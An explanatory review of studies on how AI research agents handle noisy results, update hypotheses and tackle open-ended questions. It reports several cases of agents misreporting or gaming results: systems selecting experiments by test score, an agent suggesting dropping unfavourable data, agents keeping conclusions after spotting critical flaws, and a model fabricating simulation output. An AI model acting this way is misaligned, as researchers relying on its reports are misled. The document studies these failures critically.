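A separate test set protects against mistaking a lucky result for a real improvement only if nobody uses it to choose the result. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) checked whether two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, use test scores to choose between experiments. They took sets of five finished experiments whose training, validation and test scores all gave the same ranking, and recorded which experiment each system chose to take forward. Then they reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score.

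Both systems changed their choices, which a system that ignored test scores would not have done. Agent Laboratory picked the experiment with the best validation score 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5%, and The AI Scientist did so 31.5% of the time, down from 82%. The AI Scientist picked the experiment with the worst validation score 49% of the time, up from 0%. Each figure comes from 200 trials.

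Those systems used models that are now outdated, and part of the problem was that their scaffolds showed test scores to the component making the choice. Developers can fix that without a better model. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) recommends guiding the search with a score that takes little compute and deciding what counts as a discovery with a test the agent can't access.

Readers would have trouble telling from a paper that its results were selected by test score. Luo and colleagues gave a language model 200 projects, half of which had selected results this way. The model classified 53.5% correctly from the paper alone, barely better than guessing, and 70% when it also had the logs and code.

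People who want a positive result can push agents further in this direction. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), which covers product tests rather than model training, found sessions where the agent suggested removing data from unfavourable days.

### Dropping a good idea

A test can also be too small to detect a real improvement. If the new recipe really is 0.4 points better, it will still lose a comparison of single runs about 17% of the time. With three seeds per recipe, a significance test would detect the improvement only about 37% of the time. Finding "no significant difference" in such a small test is therefore weak evidence against an idea.

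An earlier draft of *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) concluded that more training could not fix an agent's difficulty locating things on the job site Indeed, based on 0 successes out of 14 after the training. The paper corrects this conclusion, reporting that the same update scored anywhere from 0.00 to 0.86 across five seeds. Experts who graded agents' work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* also objected to broad conclusions from limited experiments.

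Agents that rerun only promising experiments are especially prone to this error. Under the rule Gao and colleagues used, agents do not rerun a change that scores below the current best. A change with a real gain of one standard deviation across seeds would score below the current best on its first run about 24% of the time. Their agents also keep a list of failed directions to avoid, so one unlucky run could make them less likely to try the same idea again.

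### What experts and models did about noise

The strongest TasteVal experts measured the spread between repeated runs at the start and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that spread. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with another seed. From the transcripts they reviewed, Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that models are worse than the experts at judging whether a result is significant. They do not report how many runs were repeated, so it is unclear how large the difference is or whether it holds for every model.

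Fable 5.1 tends to bundle several training runs into one experiment, which adds to the risk. With the same seed standard deviation of 0.3, if it picks the best of five equivalent runs, that run will score about 0.35 points above average by luck alone.

Despite both habits, Fable 5.1's estimated compute multiplier was at least as high as the experts', perhaps because TasteVal's scoring has little noise. The habits could do more harm where scores are noisy.

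Some models do allow for noise, as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did with their stricter tests in Kanke's study. But an agent can plan for noise and then ignore the plan. In one project in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent tested whether adding embeddings (lists of numbers that represent data) improved its predictions. It had planned control runs with scrambled embeddings and other seeds, and these changed the results as much as the real embeddings did. The agent had also written a rule for this situation, but its draft presented the improvement without applying the rule. After a reviewer objected, the agent wrote that it had not shown that the embeddings improved its predictions.

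### Repeating a run or trying something new

Repeats use compute that could have tested other ideas. Suppose a team has 40 runs and will adopt the idea with the best average score. The best split between repeats and new ideas depends on how much the ideas' true effects differ. The table shows the winner's expected true gain over an average idea, assuming that the standard deviation across seeds is 0.3 and that the true effects follow a normal distribution.

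| Use of 40 runs | True effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 | True effects have a standard deviation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 ideas, one run each | 0.458 | 0.068 |
| 20 ideas, two runs each | 0.457 | 0.080 |
| 10 ideas, four runs each | 0.413 | 0.085 |

When results vary as much between ideas as between seeds, trying more ideas works at least as well as repeating them. When they vary only a third as much between ideas, testing fewer ideas with more repeats works better. An agent can therefore reasonably run most experiments once early in a project, when large improvements are still available, but it should repeat more later, when it is making small adjustments to a good recipe.

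Even where single runs are the best way to pick a winner, they overestimate its advantage. With 40 single runs, the winner will look about 0.92 points better than average in the first case, twice its true advantage, and 0.68 points better in the second, ten times its true advantage. This may not matter to a team that only wants a better recipe, but a team that wants to publish the gain or decide whether it justifies slower training needs fresh runs of the winner.

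A sensible compromise is to test each idea with a single run and repeat only those that score best. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent that works this way. It first measures how much its baseline's score varies between seeds, then judges each change from one run. At the end, it reruns the best version with new seeds, reports the average of those reruns instead of the original score, and counts the improvement only if it clearly exceeds the variation between seeds.

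Repeats can also help an agent choose a diagnostic experiment. The agent has to predict what results each explanation would produce, and if it estimates those predictions from only a few runs, an experiment may look the most informative by chance. Guo tested this with simple scripted policies that had to identify defects planted in training pipelines, such as corrupted labels. With four pilot runs per estimate, one policy found 91.0% of the defects and was confidently wrong in 5.9% of cases. With 16 runs, it found 95.8% and was confidently wrong in 2.4%, but using 32 runs raised the share found only to 96.3%.

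The team should decide in advance how many random seeds to run. If it instead tests for significance at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of seeds, and stops as soon as a result is significant, a change with no effect will pass about 14% of the time.

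## Changing beliefs after an unexpected result

Random variation is only one reason a run may not give the expected result. A team that expected a gain and saw none could check the code for bugs, repeat the run with another seed, revise its hypothesis, or revise its plan, for example by switching to a more sensitive benchmark. Which of these it should do first depends on how likely each explanation is.

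### When to suspect the code

Suppose a team believes there is a 0.8 probability that a new loss function raises accuracy. If the loss helps and the code is correct, the probability that a run shows no gain is 0.1. If the loss doesn't help, or a bug keeps it from taking effect, that probability is 0.9. The team runs the experiment and sees no gain.

If the code has a bug with probability 0.05, the products in Bayes' rule are 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.171 for a useless loss, 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.076 for an unlucky run and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for a bug. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.292, gives the probability of that explanation. The table lists these probabilities and those for a much less reliable programmer.

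| Explanation | Bug in 5% of experiments | Bug in 40% of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The loss does not help | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| The loss helps, but the run was unlucky | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| The code has a bug | 0.15 | 0.70 |

If the reliable programmer wrote the code, the loss is probably useless, but bad luck is the next most likely explanation, so the team should try another seed. A second run without a gain would lower the probability of bad luck to 0.04. If the unreliable programmer wrote it, the team should read the code first, because changing the seed would not fix a bug.

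The team's confidence in the loss, including the cases where a bug hid its effect, falls from 0.80 to 0.38 in the first case but only to 0.65 in the second. If the team then checks the code and finds it correct, its confidence falls to 0.31 in both cases. In Kanke's study, 46 of the 415 experiments (11%) were not sound. If the team used that rate as its chance of a bug, the probability that a bug explains the missing gain would be 0.30. The same arithmetic applies to an insensitive benchmark, which also hides a real gain, but debugging cannot fix it.

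Many agents don't compare possible explanations when a run fails. The scaffold gives the model the run's logs and prompts it for one critique, and the agent acts on the cause given there. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that considers several causes before acting. A model proposes three to five explanations, each with evidence from the run, and a separate critic scores them. The system then uses a fixed rule to choose whether to refine the method, redesign the experiment or drop the hypothesis. Runs that produced no measurement go to a separate repair step.

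The 12 test topics included some in machine learning. The system obtained usable measurements for 11 of them, compared with 5 for a version that relied on a single critique. The repair step may account for much of this difference, and a usable measurement doesn't show that the diagnosis was right. In a blind evaluation, the complete outputs scored 52.0 out of 100, compared with 24.8 for the single-critique version, and most of the gain was in writing and running code.

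### How often agents revised their hypotheses

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains and examines both how the agents reasoned and whether they succeeded. The runs used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, each with two simple scaffolds. One, ReAct, has the model write out its reasoning along with its actions, and the other uses structured tool calls.

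Four domains mainly required the agent to carry out a procedure: simulating molecules, building surfaces for catalysis studies, operating an atomic force microscope and training a machine learning model. In three others, it had to form and test hypotheses to identify a molecule from its spectra, find which ions were in a solution or work out a hidden circuit. Planning the synthesis of a molecule fell in between.

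To study the reasoning, the researchers used traces from the ReAct scaffold, which record what the agent wrote, did and saw. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps of each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and so on. In a second pass, it linked these steps, for instance a test to the evidence it produced, or evidence to a hypothesis it contradicted. The researchers then searched the linked steps for predefined patterns. They marked a trace as containing ignored evidence if a result had no link to any later reasoning. The percentages come from 626 annotated traces out of the 25,000 runs.

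| Pattern in the trace | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Left a hypothesis untested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Never revised a hypothesis | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revised a hypothesis after evidence refuted it | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

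The figures for individual models are uncertain because the paper's appendix contradicts the table, putting the rate of revision after refutation at only 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o.

In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had three. The agent wrote that the compound wasn't this ester, but still submitted the ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations can be wrong. This simulation could have been wrong, but the agent had not checked.

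### The model and the scaffold

Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated how much different factors affected whether an agent succeeded. The model's reasoning ability, which they measured with separate questions about each domain, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success. The domain and breadth of the task accounted for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot fix the agents' reasoning.

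That conclusion goes further than the 1.5% figure supports. The two scaffolds differ mainly in how the model expresses its actions, and neither keeps a list of hypotheses or requires the agent to respond to a contradiction. The figure also measures task success, not how often agents revised their beliefs.

In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers started agents partway through a task by replaying steps from an earlier attempt. When the agent had to identify molecules or ions, replaying one or two steps from a successful attempt did not help, and the success rate rose only when the replay covered nearly the whole solution. Replaying most of a failed attempt cut the success rate to 12% or less in these domains, while in machine learning it stayed at 40% or more. Agents that started from a wrong line of reasoning rarely recovered from it, although in the ion task the replayed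 steps also used up some of the limited sample.

These results apply only partly to machine learning research. In the study's machine learning domain, the agent collects data on materials and trains a model to predict their energies to a required accuracy, but it never has to explain why a change helped. Identifying the ions in a solution, as in the chemistry tasks, is more like finding the cause of an improvement, but those tasks have one correct answer and their tests take little time. The models are also much less capable than those of late 2026. The study is good evidence of a habit to look for in newer agents, but its rates of 68% for ignoring evidence and 26% for revising a hypothesis are poor estimates of what those agents do in machine learning projects.

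### Results that the agent never mentions

An agent can use a result without writing about it, so a trace that never mentions the result doesn't prove that the agent ignored it. In one of the study's examples, GPT-4o mistook a folder for a file while setting up a molecular simulation. The annotation records no revision of this belief, but the script for a later run pointed to a file inside that folder, so the agent seems to have corrected the mistake without saying so.

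The labelling rules probably raised the count of ignored evidence too. They treated every tool output as evidence, including routine ones such as file lists, and one unused output was enough to count the whole trace. This may be why the rate was highest, at 82%, in the domains where agents mostly followed procedures, compared with 60% in those that required hypotheses. The rules also told the annotating model to leave out any link it was unsure of. Experts agreed with 95.7% of its annotations on a sample of 25 traces, but they seem to have judged mainly whether its labels and links were correct, so their agreement is weaker evidence about links it missed. The scaffold may also have hidden some evidence, since it shortened old results to 100 characters when a trace grew too long for the model.

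A more direct test would be to change the result and check whether the agent's next step changes, as Luo and colleagues did when they reversed the test scores.

Conversely, an agent can discuss a result at length and still not act on it. Fei and colleagues studied 800 projects, including some by newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8. In 82.5% of the projects, the agent identified a critical flaw in its own work and then reported its conclusion unchanged. In 60.8%, it left contrary evidence unaddressed. The researchers consider their labels for failures of self-review less certain than the rest. But labeling this kind of failure doesn't require guessing what the agent was thinking, because the flaw and the unchanged conclusion are both in its files.

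One agent in that study was scored on its average across six physics problems. After four attempts it was ahead of the reference on four problems but scored −12.1 on another, which it correctly identified as its main weakness. It tried that problem once more, decided that the data were too limited, and used its remaining effort to raise another score from 0.38 to 0.79. That added 0.07 to the average, while halving the deficit on the worst problem would have added about 1. Moving on was reasonable if the data were the limit, but one failed attempt is weak evidence that they were.

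### Stated beliefs and exact ones

Filbry and colleagues avoided having to interpret traces by asking models to state their beliefs as numbers. In their task with eight invented protein classes, the prompt gave the starting probability of each class and the information needed to work out how likely each measurement was under it. After every experiment, the model stated new probabilities. The researchers calculated the correct ones from the same results and measured the difference as a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

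KL = Σ p_exact(θ) log₂ [p_exact(θ) / p_model(θ)]

The sum is over the classes, and it is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. In the example of the new loss function, the exact probability that the loss helps was 0.31 after the code check. A team that moved only to 0.60 would have a divergence of 0.25 bits, while one that jumped to 0.01 would have 1.18. The divergence is largest when a team rules out an explanation that is still plausible. Filbry and colleagues chose this measure because they consider that the worse mistake in research.

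Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models gave probabilities that were far from the exact ones after a few experiments. The newer models often named the right class but gave it too much or too little probability, and the weaker ones did no better than guessing. Since the exact calculation used each model's own experiments, these errors come from updating rather than from a poor choice of experiment. The models also used these beliefs to choose the next experiment, so the errors probably helped explain why they scored 30 points below the ideal agent.

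With reasoning, the three newer models came close to the exact answer in the simpler version of the task, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips. In the harder version, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that it needed to run a simulation but made up the output when it had no way to run code.

The models' beliefs were much less consistent across separate conversations than within one. Filbry and colleagues asked for probabilities of related events and checked whether they obeyed basic rules, for example that a narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the cases when each question came in a new conversation. When all the questions came in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30 cases. A research agent that works across many sessions would therefore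 do well to keep its current probabilities in a file.

These models could update their beliefs correctly when given the necessary probabilities. A machine learning agent would have to estimate for itself how often its code has bugs and how much benchmark scores vary, and the protein task did not test this ability.

### Looking for evidence against a hypothesis

An agent may also learn little because it runs only experiments it expects to support its hypothesis. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guessed "even numbers rising by two" and tried 8, 10, 12 would hear "yes" and learn nothing about the guess, while trying 1, 2, 3 would show that it was too narrow. Twenty-one people eventually found the rule, six of them on their first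 announcement. These six had proposed 1.79 triples that broke their own guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for everyone else.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave similar puzzles to eleven models, counting versions with and without reasoning as separate models. Every model proposed more triples that fitted its guess than triples that broke it, and the ratio of breaking to fitting triples ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 73% of the puzzles, close to the 72% of Wason's participants who succeeded, but it faced different rules and had 45 turns instead of 45 minutes.

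The researchers then tried two techniques that psychologists had developed for people. They prompted the models either to propose a triple that was opposite to the last one in some respect, or to give both the rule and a description of everything that breaks it. With these prompts, the average success rate of the six reasoning models rose from 42% to 56%. For the five models without reasoning, the first prompt raised it from 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%.

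A machine learning team might believe that its new loss works by making training less sensitive to wrong labels. Trying the loss on more datasets with wrong labels only tests cases where the team expects a gain, like proposing 8, 10, 12 in Wason's 2-4-6 task. The team's explanation predicts no gain on a dataset with clean labels, so a gain there would show that the explanation is too narrow. A second noisy dataset could still be useful, because it could reveal that the loss helps with only one kind of labelling error.

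Human scientists also treat evidence unevenly. In several psychology studies, two-thirds of data-recording errors favoured the observer's hypothesis, according to *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*. *Novel predictions arise from contradictions* reports that reviewers judge papers more harshly when the findings contradict their own assumptions. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* says that whole fields naturally tend to presume unexpected findings are wrong, and that it is hard to tell whether they are.

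Distrusting a surprising result is reasonable when errors are common, as in the 40% column of the table, but checking only surprising results introduces bias. *Why are we not evaluating multiple competing hypotheses in ecology and evolution?* points out that scientists tend to be less rigorous about faulty data that show what they expected. If a team looks for bugs only after low scores, the remaining bugs will mostly be ones that raised scores.

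*Logical fallacies in animal model research* reports that this bias varies between fields and shrinks in double-blind experiments. A lab could try blinding agents by hiding which run contained the change until the agent finishes its analysis.

The 68% and the 26% have no human baseline, because Ríos-García and colleagues did not code human scientists' reasoning in the same way. People also leave hypotheses untested, and nobody knows how a researcher's notes would score.

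### Fixing the prediction before the run

Agents that recognize a failed hypothesis may still not know what to try next, a problem that *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* also reports. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, tried to keep failed predictions visible. Their agents train a simulated four-legged robot to cross a room full of obstacles. An earlier version of the system had drifted into making small refinements to its best configuration. In the new version, before each experiment, an agent writes on a card its prediction and the result that would count against it. Nobody can edit these entries once the experiment starts, and the outcome goes on the same card.

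In one case, a change raised the score by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. The agents recorded the hypothesis as falsified because the prediction on the card was a gain of at least 3 points. A team that only wanted a better robot would still keep the change.

In another series of experiments, agents learned from failed predictions. A new training loss made the robot's behaviour more consistent, as intended, but only by making it respond less to obstacles. A larger network didn't help either. The agents then examined the planning program that the robot was learning to imitate and found that the program had never moved sideways in about 8.65 million frames. Training on new demonstrations that included braking and sidestepping raised the score from 78.7 to 91.0, the best result of any trained robot in the study.

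The system can also consult a store of one researcher's values and habits of reasoning when it chooses a direction. When Zhang and colleagues ran it with and without this store, agents falsified 20 of 27 hypotheses with it and 19 of 27 without it, and the best trained robot came from the version without it. But the store broadened the search. Five experiments with it adjusted the robot's behaviour after training, which the other version never tried. Agents with the store also carried lessons from one line of work to another, whereas agents without it separately reached the same diagnosis of the planning program in seven lines.

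Zhang and colleagues conclude that the cards and the rest of the fixed structure prevented drift, but both versions had them. The only system without them was the earlier one, which also differed in other ways. A different researcher ran each version, so the researcher rather than the store may explain some of the differences in search. The high rate of falsified hypotheses shows that agents recorded their failures, though it could also mean that they predicted badly.

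### Keeping several explanations at once

A prediction that fails shows that something in the hypothesis is wrong, but not which part. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, have an agent write each hypothesis as a structural causal model, which specifies which quantities affect which others and by what equations. The agent keeps about six of these models at a time, and each round works as follows:

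1. The agent looks for an experiment on which the models disagree most.
2. It records each model's prediction, then runs the experiment.
3. It describes in words what each model got wrong.
4. It makes the smallest change to the model that would fix the error, such as a new parameter value, a different equation or an extra cause.
5. It checks the revised model against all earlier results and discards it if it contradicts them.

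In one simulated world, the agent first modeled a force that weakened in proportion to distance. This model overestimated the force at medium distances, so by round 30 the agent had added a term that made the force fade faster. By round 59 it had corrected the remaining errors at short range and found the true law.

With this system, GPT-5.5 found the right law on a single attempt 56% of the time across 22 simulated physical worlds, compared with 7% for an ordinary agent using the same model, and it used about a quarter fewer experiments. On networks of interacting genes, GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the entire network in 77% of cases, up from 19%. These gains count against the view that scaffolds hardly matter. Unlike the two scaffolds that Ríos-García and colleagues compared, this one organizes the agent's beliefs.

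Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well GPT-5.5 explained the physical worlds.

| Version | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 75.1 |
| Rewrites models freely instead of making targeted changes | 70.7 |
| Keeps only one hypothesis | 63.3 |
| Writes hypotheses as ordinary text | 48.2 |
| Picks experiments at random | 47.5 |
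| Ordinary agent | 51.6 |

The careful revision procedure contributed least to performance. Choosing experiments at random reduced performance the most. The system then performed slightly worse than the ordinary agent, even though it still had explicit models and revised them step by step. An agent that seems unable to revise its beliefs may therefore be running experiments whose results give it little reason to revise them.

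The parts also depend on each other. Removing targeted changes, explicit models or the choice of experiments lowers the score by 4.4, 26.9 and 27.6 points respectively. These drops total 58.9 points, far more than the full system's 23.5-point lead over the ordinary agent, so a team that copied only one part might gain nothing.

All of these tests took place in simulations, and Zhao and colleagues name noisy observations and costly experiments as the next obstacles, both of which occur in machine learning research. An agent that needs hours of GPU time for each experiment cannot practically run 59 rounds, so it would have to rule out more explanations with each run. A bug or an unlucky seed could also make it discard the right explanation.

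## Open-ended questions with no score to improve

Many research questions have neither a correct law to find, as a simulated world does, nor a score to raise, as a TasteVal task does. For example, an agent investigating whether researchers can control a language model's personality by changing its weights must decide which traits to test, how to measure them, which rival method to compare with, and how many failures would justify answering "no". Until it has decided, it can't tell which experiments are informative, and a bad decision won't show up later as a low score.

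Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule in their messy tasks, but a score still existed, so those tasks only partly test how agents handle open-ended questions. Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues used no such score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026). In their "shadow evaluation", an agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper, and an author of that paper grades the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the grader has spent months on the question.

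Anonymous conference review, the usual alternative, is much less reliable. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

### Two questions and six days

The Personas question is whether a language model's stable patterns of behaviour break down into traits that researchers can measure and adjust separately by changing the model's weights. The TabPFN question is about models that read a table of labelled examples and predict labels for new rows without further training. These models can lose accuracy without warning when the new rows differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that works without labels for the new rows, is not triggered by harmless differences, and uses a property specific to this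 kind of model.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. For each question, it had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. It had $3,000 of model use, GPU credits, a Linux machine, web access, and five days, which the researchers extended to six. David Africa, an author of the Personas paper, and Viet Nguyen, an author of the TabPFN paper, then filled in conference review forms.

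| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and by the hundreds of GPU hours of experiments that ran without trouble. They also thought the initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents had trouble getting from those hypotheses to convincing tests of them. Twelve coauthors had made forecasts before seeing any results, and their median estimate of the chance of at least a weak accept was 30%. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about technical errors expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix, but the agents fixed every technical problem except one bug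 in OpenClaw itself.

### Tests that could hardly fail

The Personas agent set aside 42 hours for exploration and planned to compare three methods. It got some encouraging results from the first and skipped the other two, so its exploration ended after five hours. It had set out to show that trained-in traits carry over to behaviour it hadn't trained. When an early test showed no such effect, it dropped the claim and used its GPU time to replicate the negative result on more and larger models.

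The agent's choice of evidence was weak in ways that more runs could not fix. It tested whether traits are independent of each other using five of them: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. These are already fairly distinct, and Africa's review notes that the results did not extend to a larger set of ten. The agent measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it. But it had trained the model on text typical of that trait, so a model that had learned only the vocabulary would have passed.

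The agent also compared the weight changes for each trait with random ones. Africa wanted the weight changes from training on ordinary instructions as a further control. Any training might change the weights more consistently than chance would, so beating random changes doesn't show that the agent had found anything specific to a trait.

The agent ran its most informative experiment late, after a reviewing subagent had scored a draft 3 out of 10. It compared its method with a rival steering method that had the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. When capacity was matched, changing the weights controlled traits no better than activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs. The agent reported this honestly. If it had run the comparison on the first day, it would have had most of the week to look for something that weight changes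 can do and steering can't, which is what Africa's review asked for.

### Six failures and a general claim

The TabPFN agent tried six ways of using the model's internal workings to detect a loss of accuracy. It rejected all six within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and never looked for another. Instead, it argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about the negative result.

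Six failures are weak evidence for that general claim. Suppose the agent started with even odds that some internal signal works, and that if any do, it is 3 out of 30 plausible ones. Six signals picked at random from those 30 would all be useless about half the time, so six reliable failures should lower the probability that some signal works only from 0.50 to 0.33. If each test had only a 50% chance of detecting a working signal, the probability should fall only to 0.42. The agent's tests were small and mostly used artificial changes to the data, so their statistical power may well have been low. Nguyen wrote that in their experience these signals don't work, so the individual results may be right, but the review objects to generalizing from them.

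The agent also concluded that no detector can identify when the correct labels change but the inputs don't. This needs no experiment, since a detector without access to new labels receives the same data whether or not the correct labels change. An experiment testing it would have zero expected information gain, in the sense used in the earlier section on informative experiments.

The agent instead offered an alarm that relies on the model's confidence in its predictions. The task required a method that exploits something specific to this kind of model, but the alarm would work with almost any model. Nguyen considered it a copy of published methods. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes and 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The agent compared it with rival detectors only on artificial changes, and used its own version of one rival although the original code was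 public.

### Criticism that led to caveats

Each agent could send its draft to three outside reviewing tools and to a subagent that saw only the paper and the review form. The subagent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and many of its criticisms matched the experts', so the agents had plenty of warning. It called the traits "the friendliest possible case" and pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't prove that nothing works.

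The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, much as the agents that Fei and colleagues studied reported conclusions even after finding critical flaws in them. They ran extra experiments that reviewers asked for, but neither agent replaced its data or reconsidered its choice of method. This was partly because the reviews listed serious faults alongside many trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. Both agents also relied too much on the most lenient tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts. Zhang and colleagues likewise concluded that nobody should trust this tool's scores on their own.

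Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers may be better at judging research than agents are at doing it, in which case developers could use the reviews to train better agents. Two bad papers can't establish this, as they acknowledge, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

The Personas agent used just over a third of its model budget and the TabPFN agent used about 40%, although both could check their remaining time and money at any point and had instructions to use what was left. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work far more slowly.

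### How much two rejections can show

Two rejections barely distinguish agents that occasionally succeed from agents that never do, because agents that could produce an acceptable paper on 30% of such questions would still fail on both 49% of the time. The logs are better evidence because they show the same pattern in both projects. The agents formed a reasonable hypothesis, ran a small test, rejected the hypothesis early and settled for a less interesting claim.

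Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way, which could have biased their reviews. In a side comment marked as one to leave out of a real review, Africa complains that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". But the reviewing subagent, which had no rival answer of its own, made many of the same criticisms, and most of them concern specific faults that other experts could check.

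A more serious gap is that no human researcher attempted the questions under the same limits. The original authors had months and used far more GPU time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left much of their budget unused, and that the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments, not their number. More time alone would therefore probably not have made these two papers acceptable, but we still don't know whether a capable newcomer to the field would have written an acceptable one in six days.

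The agents also had to submit a paper and could not decline to answer, which may have encouraged the TabPFN agent to write up a negative result. This requirement explains why the agent wrote something on the last day, but it is a poor explanation for why it gave up on every approach on the first day.

The OpenClaw scaffold had a bug that crashed sessions, and the agent lost its accumulated context with each crash. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run. When Kirgis and colleagues asked the twelve forecasters whether a better scaffold could prevent failure, three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no. The researchers had already tried to fix the lack of exploration in earlier trial runs by barring the agent from writing its paper in the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough, but this did not solve the problem. They also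 asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold, but it made sweeping changes based on a single example.

The researchers repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to test whether another model and scaffold would do better. Sol found a dataset with real changes in it, which Opus 4.8 had barely used. Otherwise the result was similar. Sol's experiments were too small to support a conclusion, and it produced a negative finding and no new contribution. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Most of the money went on trying out hypotheses, so little remained when Sol began to test a candidate at larger scale. The repeat is evidence that OpenClaw alone was not to blame. But it covers only one question, and the researchers judged the result themselves instead of reporting a score from Nguyen.

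Both models are now old. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research, but they planned to run Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on more papers. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say they intend to repeat shadow evaluations regularly and would like people who disagree with them to help. The core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and its members say these doubts could have influenced how they designed the study and read the logs.

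### Lack of ideas or lock-in

The coauthors don't agree on why the agents failed. Some blame a lack of creativity, saying the agents had good ideas at the start but could not invent a better test or a new framing when those failed. Others describe "epistemic lock-in", meaning the agents committed to a view and could no longer make good use of feedback. Other possible causes are short-sightedness and faulty reasoning. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, since an agent that lacks ideas needs a better model or a human suggestion, while a locked-in agent might only need a fresh start.

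*Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) offers some evidence for lock-in on tasks that do have scores. Separate runs of the same agent on the same task often stalled at quite different scores and stayed there even with much more compute. Since other runs of the same agent did better, a lack of ability alone can't explain the stalls. The paper proposes copying the agent's files into several parallel runs, clearing the conversation in each, letting them work for a while, and continuing from the best. Across 13 tasks, with the same compute, this improved the average normalized score by 66.0% over a single run and by 44.4% over the best of several independent runs.

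The method needs a score to decide which run to continue, so it doesn't transfer directly to the shadow evaluations. The OpenClaw bug is a rough substitute. It cleared the TabPFN agent's conversation 14 times and pointed it back to its project files, and the agent kept going in the same direction each time, so the long conversation was probably not the only cause. The files recorded that the earlier approaches had failed, and an agent that relies on that record has little reason to reopen the question. A better test of lock-in would give a new agent the original question and the data but none of the conclusions. The agents in the shadow evaluations could have done this with subagents, but they rarely used them to start again.

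### Making agents stay with a direction

A different remedy is to stop agents from giving up on a direction too early. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tested this in Station, a system where six agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and publish papers for each other to read. Three agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro, two used Claude Opus 4.8 and one used GPT-5.5.

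Du and Chung added two mechanisms. A supervising agent makes each research agent submit a proposal and follow it for a fixed period, changing direction only in exceptional cases, such as when an essential software package is missing. Every agent must also stop at regular intervals and assess whether a human researcher in the field would find its work new and important. GPT-5.5 writes all of these assessments, whichever model the agent normally uses.

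The agents received the main questions of three published papers and materials such as trained models, but no web access. Du and Chung divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts and counted how many appeared in the final report with supporting evidence.

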